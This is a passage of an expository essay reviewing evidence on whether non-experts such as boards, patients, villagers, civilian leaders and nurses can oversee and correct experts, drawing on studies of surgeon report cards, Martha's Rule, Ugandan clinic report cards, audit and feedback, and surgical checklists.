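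Spain's regional savings banks, the cajas, lent heavily to property developers before the crisis. Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, found that the kinds of loans a caja held at the height of the crisis had little connection with the rules for appointing its board or the role political parties played on it. But cajas whose chairmen had postgraduate education and banking experience tended to have fewer bad loans. Many of these chairmen had executive powers, however, so the result may reflect who ran the banks more than who oversaw them.

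Expert directors may also use their influence to benefit someone other than the shareholders. In 2008 Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate published a study of financial experts on the boards of large American companies outside finance. Companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards, but the extra loans went mainly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Banks could lend to these companies safely, but the companies had little use for the money. Companies with investment bankers on their boards issued more bonds and made worse acquisitions. The experts clearly changed what managers did, but they did not improve the managers' work for shareholders.

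### A test from California's school boards

Comparing boards is difficult because their members are not chosen at random. In California, school districts with more educators (current or former teachers, principals or other school administrators) on the board have lower test scores, but voters may turn to educators because scores are low. *School Boards and Education Production* (Shi and Singleton, 2023) avoids this problem by using the random order of names on the ballot, which California draws after the deadline for candidates to register. The candidate listed first is about 10 percentage points more likely to win, and sometimes that candidate is, by chance, an educator.

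Listing an educator first on the ballot raised the average number of educators elected from 0.54 to about 0.68. To estimate the effect of one additional educator, the researchers compare districts where an educator happened to be listed first with similar districts where someone else was, then divide the difference in outcomes by the 0.14 extra educators elected. For example, if teachers' pay ended up 0.34% higher in the first group, one more educator would raise it by about 2.4%. The comparison controls for the share of candidates who were educators, because a contest with more of them is more likely to have one listed first.

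Electing one more educator raised teachers' pay by about 2% after four years. It also left the district with about 1.3 fewer charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, although that estimate is less certain. The estimated effects on students' test scores were negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out all but a very small improvement in reading. High school graduation rates did not change.

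Shi and Singleton think the educators shifted negotiations in favour of the teachers' unions. In a separate survey of board members, educators were 40% more likely than others to say a union had endorsed them. Like the German health ministers who were doctors, the educators on the boards may have served their own profession more than the public.

This is the strongest evidence in this field on the effect of overseers' expertise, because districts got the extra educator by chance. But it compares educators with other board members, so it does not measure how much a lay board contributes. A school board also hires the superintendent, sets the budget and negotiates pay rather than teaching classes, so a member who knows how to teach reading may have few chances to use that knowledge.

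### What a hospital board can see

Chile's hospital reform suggests that appointing better chief executives can reduce deaths. To do more than appoint, a hospital board has to find out how good the care is, and many boards have paid little attention to it. In 2010 Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein reported a survey of more than 700 board chairs at non-profit American hospitals. Fewer than half said that quality of care was one of their board's top two priorities. Some of the hospitals scored low on how reliably they gave standard treatments for conditions such as heart attacks and pneumonia. None of the chairs at these hospitals thought their hospital was worse than the typical American hospital, and 58% thought it was better.

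Boards of high-scoring hospitals paid more attention to quality. In 2009 Joanna Jiang and colleagues linked several board practices, such as having a quality committee, with better care and lower death rates. In 2015 Thomas Tsai and colleagues found that managers in American and English hospitals monitored quality more effectively where the board paid more attention to it. These findings are all correlations. A board's questions may lead managers to improve care, but good managers may also bring quality to the board's attention.

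The failure at Stafford Hospital in England shows that a board can miss serious problems that take no medical knowledge to recognize. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, cut more than 150 posts in 2006 and 2007 to save money while seeking greater independence from the government. Patients lay in soiled sheets and could not reach their drinking water. Receptionists with no clinical training decided how urgently emergency patients needed care. The national regulator published its findings in 2009, and the barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013.

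In 2007 a published comparison put the hospital's death rate 27% above what its mix of patients would predict. The trust blamed errors in how it had recorded patients' conditions. This was possible, and Francis later warned against using such figures to estimate how many deaths were avoidable. But the board could have escalated by asking outside reviewers to check a sample of patient records. It could also have read the complaints from patients and their families, and asked how many nurses each ward needed and how many it had. A 2008 review found the hospital about 120 nurses short. A director walking through a ward could have seen that patients could not reach their water.

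Discovering the shortage and paying for more nurses would have been correction by the board, because the existing staff could then have given better care. Instead, the chair and the chief executive left shortly before the regulator's report appeared. Inquiries study hospitals that have already failed, so they can't show how often the same warning signs are false alarms.

### Civilian leaders and their generals

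Elected leaders usually know less about war than their generals do, and they must judge a plan before they can see its outcome. In 1957 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should set the aims of a war and leave military matters to professional officers. Eliot Cohen, a scholar of military strategy, disagreed in *Supreme Command* (2002). He argued that Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion succeeded partly by questioning their commanders relentlessly about details as well as aims. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian has the final say.

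In one of Cohen's examples, a 1941 military exercise assumed that Germany had landed five divisions on the English coast. Churchill asked how many ships this would take and how the Germans would protect them, then suggested that the same officers plan a British landing of the same size in France. If the assumptions were realistic for the Germans, they should have been realistic for the British too. A layperson can ask for this kind of consistency check, and in answering, the officers may realize that their assumptions are unrealistic.

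In 1947 Ben-Gurion spent weeks interviewing members of the Haganah, the main Jewish militia in Palestine, about its units and weapons. He concluded that it was preparing to fight local irregulars when it would soon face the armies of neighbouring states, and pressed it to prepare for those armies. If the same commanders prepared better as a result, he had corrected them. Lincoln is famous instead for replacing commanders. He tried several in the eastern theatre of the American Civil War before bringing in Ulysses Grant, whom he had learned about partly through Charles Dana, an official the War Department had sent to Grant's headquarters to report on him.

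Michael Desch, a political scientist, argued in 2007 that the Bush administration had followed Cohen's approach in Iraq with disastrous results. Civilian officials had questioned the army's plans closely and pressed for a smaller invasion force, despite warnings from senior officers that occupying the country would take far more troops. Cohen's defenders can reply that a dialogue requires the civilian to listen as well, but the theory can't be tested if close questioning counts as good practice only when it turns out well. Peter Feaver, who has applied principal-agent theory to civilians and soldiers, points to George W. Bush's decision in 2007 to send more troops to Iraq against the advice of most of his senior commanders and put a new general, David Petraeus, in charge. Violence later fell sharply, though historians disagree about how much the extra troops contributed. Even if the decision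 was right, Bush replaced the plan and the general rather than improving the old general's work.

Cohen chose his four leaders as examples of great wartime leadership, and all four won their wars. Hitler also interfered in military details and overruled his generals, often with terrible results for his army. A fairer test would compare leaders who questioned their generals closely with leaders who did not, across wars chosen without regard to who won. Some of Cohen's leaders also had military experience. Churchill had trained as an army officer, fought in several wars and twice been the minister in charge of the navy.

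## Studies of patients who choose and challenge clinicians

Patients usually have less help judging doctors than a hospital board, which can hire advisers. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why patients struggle to judge their care. People can judge a bakery by buying its bread many times, but few have the same serious illness often enough to compare treatments, and nobody can try out an operation beforehand. Recovery is also hard to predict, which helps make medical care a credence good. Arrow argued that societies partly make up for this by licensing doctors and expecting them to put a patient's health before their own income.

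Arrow's argument is about what patients can learn from their own treatment. It applies less well to a patient who can look up how a surgeon's last 200 patients fared. Patients also know some things better than the doctor, such as which drugs they actually take and whether they feel worse than yesterday.

### Choosing a hospital in England

From 2006, English doctors who referred a patient to hospital had to offer a choice of five hospitals (Plausibly Exogenous, *Patient Choice*, 2024). *Free to Choose?* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, 2016) studied how this reform affected heart-bypass patients, using a statistical model that accounts for the earlier limits on patients' options. After the reform, patients responded more to hospitals' clinical quality, and the paper estimates that their choice of better hospitals modestly reduced deaths. An earlier version found larger effects among sicker and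 better-informed patients.

Gaynor and colleagues also found evidence that hospitals raised their quality once they could lose patients more easily. Two studies of heart attacks support this. Zack Cooper and colleagues in 2011, and Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper in 2013, found that deaths fell more after the reform at hospitals with more rivals nearby. Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so better choices cannot explain the difference. Critics led by Allyson Pollock objected that the evidence did not show how competition for planned operations would change emergency care. Hospitals under pressure can also improve by recruiting better cardiologists, so these results do not establish that the same doctors did better work.

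### Report cards on heart surgeons

New York State began publishing death rates after bypass surgery in 1990, first for hospitals and then, after a newspaper sued, for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Suppose that 6 of a surgeon's 200 patients die, that a statistical model predicts 4 deaths from the patients' ages and illnesses, and that 3% of bypass patients die across the state. New York's method gives an adjusted rate of

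(6 / 4) × 3% = 4.5%.

A surgeon who also lost 6 patients, but whose patients were so ill that the model predicted 8 deaths, would get 2.25%.

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Patients' choices probably explain little of this decline. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed bypass patients in Pennsylvania and found that only 12% had known about that state's report card before their operation. Fewer than 1% both knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had much influence on their choice.

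Patients who used the ratings would have benefited. Ashish Jha and Epstein found in 2006 that New Yorkers who picked a surgeon or hospital from the top quarter of the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. Yet good ratings did not bring in more patients. Surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave after each report, so their departure may explain part of the improvement.

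Some surgeons seem to have protected their ratings by avoiding sick patients. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and two co-authors tested this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by comparing elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after the report cards. Studying only bypass patients could have been misleading because surgeons decide whom to operate on, so the researchers also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery.

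In the two states with report cards, the patients who received bypass surgery became a healthier group relative to those elsewhere, judging by their hospital spending in the year before admission. Surgeons performed more operations, but the extra ones went to healthier patients. More of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. But sicker heart-attack patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat, and Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run. Surgeons can engage in a form of reward hacking by declining patients who show signs of risk that the state's model leaves out, such as looking frail, to improve their scores.

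Other surgeons used the figures to find out what they were doing wrong. At St Peter's Hospital in Albany, about a quarter of emergency bypass patients died in 1992, far more than in the state as a whole. The surgeons reviewed the cases and concluded that they had been operating on unstable patients too soon. They began to stabilise these patients first, and in 1993 no emergency patient died. One good year at one hospital could be partly luck, but the example shows how a state that measures outcomes can alert surgeons to a problem they have the knowledge to correct.

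### Why surgeons responded to their ratings

A report card might lead a surgeon to improve for fear of losing patients, because it is unpleasant to learn that colleagues do better, or for both reasons. Jonathan Kolstad separated these motives in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), using data from Pennsylvania.

To measure the threat of losing patients, Kolstad modelled how patients chose surgeons and estimated how much the report cards changed each surgeon's financial reward for quality. That change depends on the local market, because a surgeon with several good rivals nearby has more to lose from a bad rating than the only heart surgeon in a region.

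Kolstad measured the effect of surgeons learning how they compared by using the part of the report card that was new to them. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients had died, but not how many deaths the state's model predicted for such patients or how their colleagues had done on the same scale. The two surgeons in the example above each lost six patients, but one learned that this was worse than expected and the other that it was better.

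Some surgeons got bad news in places where patients had few alternatives, while others faced many rivals but got no bad news. Kolstad compared how their results changed afterwards to estimate the effects of the news and the competition separately. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the new information as to the financial incentive.

The states had published the ratings partly to help patients choose, but few patients used them. If Kolstad is right, the ratings still led the same surgeons to do better work, so data meant for selection resulted in correction.

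Kolstad calls the larger response intrinsic, but it could come partly from surgeons wanting to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues. If so, private feedback might have less effect than a published rating. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) draws on Dranove's study and one by Chen and Meinecke to argue that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them. However, health authorities have changed doctors' prescribing by writing to them privately. Luck also complicates the estimates, because a surgeon who has an unlucky year will usually do better the next. Kolstad measures quality by risk-adjusted death rate, so a surgeon could in principle improve the score by turning away patients whose risk the adjustment underestimates.

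### Patients who show what they know

Patients can also try to influence a doctor during the appointment. Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Wei Zhang tested this in China for *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse* (2011) by training pairs of people to visit the same doctor with identical flu-like complaints. One of each pair only described the symptoms, while the other also asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate.

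The question made doctors less likely to prescribe antibiotics and lowered the drug bill. Doctors also told these patients more about side effects, although the consultations were less pleasant. Both patients saw the same doctor, so the change is correction, and the patient needed only one sentence of medical knowledge. The correction was probably elicitation, because the doctors would have known that antibiotics do not cure flu.

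One reason the doctors had not acted on this knowledge was that Chinese hospitals earned income from the drugs they sold. In a later experiment, Currie, Lin and Juanjuan Meng had some patients indicate that they would buy their medicine elsewhere, and doctors then prescribed fewer antibiotics. The researchers concluded that the overuse came mainly from doctors' incentives, not patients' demands.

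Doctors may also give way to a patient who is wrong. In an American experiment published in 2005, Richard Kravitz and colleagues sent actors to 152 doctors. Some described the symptoms of major depression, which often calls for medication. Others described adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress for which antidepressants have little proven benefit. The actors either made no request, asked whether a medicine might help, or asked for a brand they had seen advertised on television. This is how often they received an antidepressant:

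| Patient's request | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% |
| Any medicine that might help | 76% | 39% |
| The advertised brand | 53% | 55% |

For every 100 patients, the general request added 45 prescriptions in major depression, where the drug was likely to help, and 29 in adjustment disorder, where it was not. The request for a brand added 22 in major depression and 45 in adjustment disorder. As with an expert who reconsiders answers under questioning, the benefit depends on whether the doctor resists bad suggestions more firmly than good ones. These doctors were only moderately more resistant to the general request when the drug was unlikely to help, and they were no more resistant to the brand request.

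### Doctors as patients

Patients who are doctors know far more than the actors in these experiments pretended to know. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi, 2016) compared how obstetricians treated pregnant doctors and similar women who were not doctors. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section, and they had better health outcomes. Only about a quarter of the difference arose because doctors went to different obstetricians or hospitals. Most of it came from how obstetricians treated the patients they had.

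Financial incentives seem to explain much of the rest. Obstetricians often earn more from a caesarean, but some Californian hospitals pay them in a way that removes this reward. The incentive strongly affected caesarean rates among patients who were not doctors, but barely affected them among patients who were. Obstetricians apparently find it harder to recommend an operation for the fee when the patient is informed.

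Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena found a much smaller benefit in *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (2021). They studied patients covered by the American military's health system and checked whether their care followed guidelines on which treatments to have and which to avoid. Patients who were doctors themselves did only slightly better than comparable patients who were not. Frakes and his co-authors treat this as an upper limit on what educating patients could achieve, since no campaign will teach the public as much as medical school does.

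Studies from Europe also suggest that expertise has limited effects. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues examined 63 guidelines on medication in Sweden and found that doctors and their close relatives followed them less often than similar patients did, by 3.8 percentage points from a base of 54.4%. The doctors and relatives may have had good reasons to depart from the guidelines, so their care was not necessarily worse. Elisabeth Artmann, Hessel Oosterbeek and Bas van der Klaauw measured health more directly in the Netherlands, where a lottery decided who could enter medical school. They compared the parents of almost 22,000 applicants who won or lost the lottery, and found that having a child who became a doctor made no important difference to parents' use of health care or their death rates.

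These findings are compatible if knowledge mainly protects patients from a doctor who has a reason to give them the wrong treatment. Whether to perform a caesarean is a single expensive decision in which the obstetrician may have a financial interest. Guidelines cover many routine decisions, such as whether to take a statin, where the doctor usually has no reason to mislead the patient. The two American studies also measured different things, so they do not test this explanation directly.

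### A healthy patient at 180 dentists

Studies of real patients rarely establish which treatment was right. Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel avoided this problem in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020) by sending one test patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 Swiss dentists. Of these, 28% recommended treatment, and they disagreed widely about what to do. Dentists with shorter waits for appointments were more likely to recommend unnecessary work, perhaps because they had fewer patients and needed the income.

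In some visits, the patient signalled that he had sought information about his teeth elsewhere, but this did not significantly reduce unnecessary recommendations. With the ordinary script, dentists recommended fewer unnecessary treatments when the patient appeared wealthier. The contrast with the Chinese experiment may reflect what each patient said. By asking about antibiotics, the patient in China challenged the treatment that the doctor was about to prescribe, while the dental patient showed only that he had access to advice. The dentists may also have believed that the treatment was necessary, in which case a hint that they might be caught would not deter them.

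### Mistakes in the medical record

Patients can notice that a record lists the wrong drug without knowing any medicine. Sigall Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three American health systems that let people read their doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note and answered the questions, 21% reported finding a mistake, and 42% of those who found one thought it was serious. The mistakes patients considered very serious most often concerned diagnoses, medical history, and medications or allergies. Some patients found notes that belonged to someone else.

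The survey recorded patients' opinions, and no doctor checked them. In an earlier pilot, published by Bell and colleagues in 2017, patients at a Boston hospital could comment on their notes, and clinicians reviewed the problems they reported. About a fifth of the 260 comments reported a possible mistake. Clinicians judged 64% of the reported problems to be definite or possible safety concerns. Of the cases they confirmed with the patient, 57% led to a change in the record or in the patient's care.

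Patients can correct a doctor's prescription by pointing out an allergy missing from their record. The doctor still knows more about medicine, but that doesn't matter here, because the patient is supplying a fact the doctor knows how to use. Patients can do little to correct the reasoning behind a diagnosis. They can confirm that the pain began on Tuesday without being able to tell whether the doctor has drawn the right conclusion from it.

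### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021. Her parents had told staff they were worried about her, and an inquest found that a change in her care could have prevented her death. Her mother, Merope Mills, campaigned for a right to a second opinion. Under the resulting scheme, Martha's Rule, patients and families who think staff are ignoring a decline can phone for an urgent review by a critical-care outreach team, according to the BBC's *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success*. Staff can also request a review, and patients should be asked every day whether they feel better or worse.

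This is escalation, and the caller only has to judge that something is wrong. By July 2026, patients, families and staff had made more than 19,000 calls, as Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports. A detailed breakdown in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026:

| Result of the call | Calls | Share of all calls |
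|---|---|---|
| Not acute deterioration | 9,145 | 68% |
| Acute deterioration, advice only | 1,832 | 14% |
| Acute deterioration, treatment changed without a transfer | 1,930 | 14% |
| Acute deterioration, care transferred | 574 | 4% |

The 574 transfers include referrals to specialists and moves to other hospitals. Only 200 were to intensive care or high-dependency units. The changes in treatment range from blood tests and antibiotics to emergency operations.

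Families made 72% of the calls. Acute deterioration was the concern in 29% of family calls and 60% of staff calls. More than 3,300 of the other calls were about a different clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a medication problem, and a similar number were about poor communication, so the other calls were not necessarily false alarms.

Hospitals also use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature to detect patients who are getting worse. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration between June 2025 and March 2026. In 81% of these cases, the score would not have triggered a review, yet 69% of those patients had their treatment changed or their care transferred. NHS England says this suggests that the calls identify patients whom the scores miss, but urges caution in interpreting the figures.

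Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what would have happened to these patients if no one had called. A nurse might have noticed the decline an hour later, or the ward doctor might already have planned the blood test. The figures also don't show whether the changes helped, how many worried families did not call, or whether ward teams now listen more carefully to families.

An earlier trial shows that the number of calls is a poor guide to lives saved. In the MERIT study, published in 2005, Ken Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce emergency teams that staff could call or to carry on as before. Staff with access to the teams called for help far more often, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. The hospitals without the new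 teams also improved during the trial, which made any benefit harder to detect.

There is better evidence that families can tell when a patient is getting worse. Staff at a children's hospital in Melbourne routinely asked parents whether they thought their child was getting worse, so researchers could compare the children of worried parents with the other children. Erin Mills and colleagues reported in 2025 that the children of worried parents were about four times as likely to need intensive care. In nearly a fifth of the cases in which parents were worried, they said so before any vital sign was abnormal. A call prompted by a parent's worry is therefore much more likely to identify a child who needs intensive care than a review of a patient picked at random, although most children of worried parents did not need it.

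Martha's Rule now also covers staff and patients outside the wards. In a pilot at seven NHS trusts, people made 69 calls from emergency departments over about six months, and some led to urgent surgery or intensive care. All English emergency departments are due to adopt the scheme by March 2028. A three-year national study that began in July 2026 is examining how hospitals put it into practice.

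### Villagers and their clinics in Uganda

Whole communities can also monitor clinicians. Björkman and Svensson (2006), in *Power to the People*, tested this with a randomised trial in Uganda, which covered 50 rural health centres, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*. The researchers surveyed households and clinics and used the results to write a report card for each health centre in the treatment group. Villagers and staff discussed the findings, first separately and then together, and agreed on what each side would do.

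A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in the communities that had received the programme, according to results published in 2009. Infants weighed more, people used the clinics more, and staff were absent less often. Villagers did not need medical training to notice that a nurse was absent or that patients were waiting for hours. If the same staff worked harder because villagers were watching them, then laypeople corrected health workers on a large scale.

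When the programme was repeated in a much larger trial, child deaths did not fall on average. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, copied the original programme as closely as they could at 187 Ugandan health centres and followed 7,288 households. After 20 months, the quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction had each risen by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. But villagers used the clinics no more than before and did not monitor the staff more closely.

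The small improvement in treatment therefore seems to have come from the staff's own reaction to the programme. Like Kolstad's surgeons, they had received information about how they compared with others. Raffler and colleagues suggest that health workers may have ordered drugs more promptly or stopped taking them to sell privately, neither of which would require a new medical skill.

Across Uganda, deaths before the age of five fell from 117 to 59 per 1,000 children between the start of the first trial and the start of the second. Simple improvements, such as getting sick children to a clinic, save more lives where more children are dying of treatable illnesses. Within the larger trial, child deaths did fall significantly in the areas that had recorded any at the start. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where the death rate was 145 per 1,000, also reduced child deaths and increased the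 use of clinics, but did not measurably change the quality of treatment. Programmes in Indonesia and Tanzania, where death rates were much lower, had no significant effects. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the countries differ in many other ways.

Chance may also have exaggerated the effect in the first trial. With only 50 health centres, an estimated effect on a rare event such as a child's death has to be large to stand out from random variation. The larger trial could more easily detect a modest effect.

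Giving villagers data on the clinic's performance seems to matter. In 2017 Björkman (now publishing as Björkman Nyqvist), Damien de Walque and Svensson reported that the original programme's benefits had lasted for several years. They also reported a second experiment, in which villagers and staff met without the data. These meetings had no effect on care or health. Villagers who had the data were better at identifying problems that staff could solve locally, whereas those without it tended to raise problems outside the clinic's control.

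Information may still achieve little if the people who receive it have no power over the staff. Ugandan villagers could not dismiss nurses or cut their pay, and staff could plausibly blame the government for shortages. In the larger trial, the effect on the quality of treatment was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who had authority over the staff, attended the meetings. But Raffler and colleagues did not assign officials to meetings at random, and officials may have been more likely to attend where clinics were already ready to improve.

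## Trials in which outsiders set out to change what experts do

In Uganda, researchers gave villagers data about their clinic and left the villagers to influence the staff. Outsiders can also approach experts directly, with performance figures, a checklist, advice or a formula. If a trial assigns this help at random, better work in the helped group is unlikely to come from selecting or replacing experts, especially if the trial lasts only a few months. But an outsider who knows less than the expert has to get the missing knowledge from the expert's peers, published guidelines, records of past results or another source.

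### Showing doctors their own figures

In audit and feedback, someone measures how often health professionals follow a recommended practice, compares this with a standard and tells them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review updated in 2026, covers 292 randomised trials, most of them with doctors. In the 177 trials that allowed a simple comparison with a control group, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. With that improvement, doctors who had followed a guideline for 60% of their patients would follow it for about 63%. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. The average, giving larger trials more weight, was 6.2 points. Many trials combined feedback with lessons or reminders, so feedback alone does not account for all of the improvement.

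Feedback tended to work better when the professionals had performed poorly at the start, when it reported on one person rather than a team, and when it came with a specific plan for improvement. It also helped if a colleague the recipient already knew supported the programme. The effect was larger when feedback compared recipients with the best performers, but not measurably larger when it compared them with the average of all peers. Most of these patterns come from comparisons between trials, which may also have differed in other ways.

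Evidence that feedback makes doctors provide less low-value care is weaker. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six trials and found that feedback may slightly reduce such care, but the effects varied so much that a new programme could plausibly increase it.

An auditor who doesn't know how to examine an eye can still count how many diabetic patients had their eyes examined. The medical knowledge comes from the guideline, and the doctor usually knows how to follow it. The auditor measures how often doctors follow it and sometimes helps with planning. If the guideline is wrong, the same feedback will make care worse.

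The English government tested a cheap form of feedback on general practitioners (GPs) who prescribed a lot of antibiotics. In *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (2016), Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues identified 1,581 practices whose prescribing was in the top fifth for their area and randomly chose half of them. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every GP in the chosen practices, telling them that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics. She also suggested that they could advise patients on looking after themselves, offer a prescription to use only if the illness persisted, and discuss the problem with colleagues.

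Over the next six months, practices that got the letter dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, compared with 131.3 in the other practices. This 3.3% difference amounted to about 73,000 fewer items, and the printing and postage cost £4,335. When the other practices received the letter too, the difference shrank until it was no longer significant. Posters and leaflets for patients about the dangers of unnecessary antibiotics had no measurable effect. England's Chief Medical Officer now writes to the highest prescribers every year, according to *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* (Gold, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2021).

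The letter contained no medical knowledge that GPs lacked. Its three suggestions came from existing professional guidance, and the comparison came from public data. The researchers added a sender whom doctors would take seriously and a message that was hard to misread, though we can't tell from the trial which part of the letter mattered. As with the surgeon report cards, the doctors seem to have responded to learning how they compared with others.

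Prescribing fewer antibiotics does not necessarily improve care, and Hallsworth and colleagues did not measure patients' health. A GP quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* pointed out that some doctors prescribe more because of the patients they have. But the decline was concentrated in the drugs that GPs usually give for coughs and sore throats. Unnecessary prescriptions are common for these complaints, which suggests that most of the change was for the better.

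### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks that it has the right patient, that someone has given antibiotics within the last hour, and that no sponge is missing. Team members also introduce themselves by name. Any surgeon knows these things matter, so the checklist is meant to keep the team from forgetting to do them.

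Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a complication fell from 11% to 7%.

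One obvious reason for this improvement is that more patients received antibiotics correctly. The share rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. But at one hospital, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and this share did not change. Complications there still fell, from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could be the reason, or staff may have been more careful because they knew about the study. The study had no comparison group, so the cause could also be unrelated to the checklist.

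The government of Ontario, Canada, then made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. The data are consistent with a modest reduction in deaths, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues had found.

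The hospitals may have used the checklist differently. In the original study, researchers told each hospital where its care was falling short, a local leader trained the staff, and the research team visited. Ontario supplied materials but did not require teams to train together. Its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that figure in an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. If a principal can see only the completed form, experts may fill it in without changing how they work.

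Ontario's patients also faced less risk to begin with, and most of them went home the same day. This cannot be the whole explanation, because complications also fell in the rich-country hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, from 10.3% to 7.1%. The original study may have overestimated the benefit. In 2015 Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist probably helps teams that really use it, but it may save fewer lives than the first results suggested.

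### Nurses who could stop a doctor

Doctors in intensive care often insert a thin tube called a catheter into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood this way and cause fatal infections. American guidelines describe ways to prevent many of these infections, such as washing hands, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine and covering the patient with sterile drapes.

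Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004), in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit*, describe how one unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore got doctors to follow the guidelines. Doctors had been collecting equipment from eight places, so in 1999 the unit put it all on one cart. In 2001, nurses with a checklist secretly watched doctors insert or replace 26 catheters. The doctors followed all the guidelines only 62% of the time. The unit then gave nurses the authority to stop any doctor who broke the guidelines, except in an emergency. If the doctor refused to correct the mistake, the nurse could page the senior physician.

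In the first month, nurses had to intervene in 12 of 38 procedures. This was a simple form of correction, in which the same doctor did the same procedure better because a less expert colleague objected. The nurses watched closely and relied on the guideline for expertise. Senior physicians gave them authority, which nurses said made them more comfortable speaking up. Infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 days of catheter use in early 1998 to none in late 2002. They also fell from 5.7 to 1.6 in a comparison unit that received only the training, so the nurses' new authority was not the only cause.

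Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, extended the programme to 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The organisers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, a disinfectant they could order without knowing how to insert a catheter. Six weeks later, 56 of the 67 hospitals had it, whereas only 13 had previously included it in their catheter kits.

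The researchers could not assign the programme at random because all the units wanted to choose when to start. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that later controlled studies, including a randomised trial elsewhere, suggest the effect was probably real. When England tried to copy the programme, infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, but *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that hospitals varied widely in how they detected and reported infections. Julian Bion and colleagues, who evaluated the English programme in 2013, thought the fall was probably part of a wider national decline.

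Popular accounts often gave the checklist credit for Michigan's success. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues rejected this in 2011, and *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* summarises their view that the programme was a complex social intervention. The three checklist programmes differed in more than their results:

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario | Michigan |
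|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Pilot hospitals with a local leader | Nearly all surgical hospitals | Units that volunteered |
| Support | Lectures, training videos and visits | Written materials, with no required team training | Calls every two weeks, coaching and statewide meetings |
| What outsiders monitored | Safety steps and complications | Reported use of the checklist | Infections |
| Who could enforce it | The operating team | The operating team | A nurse, who could stop the doctor |
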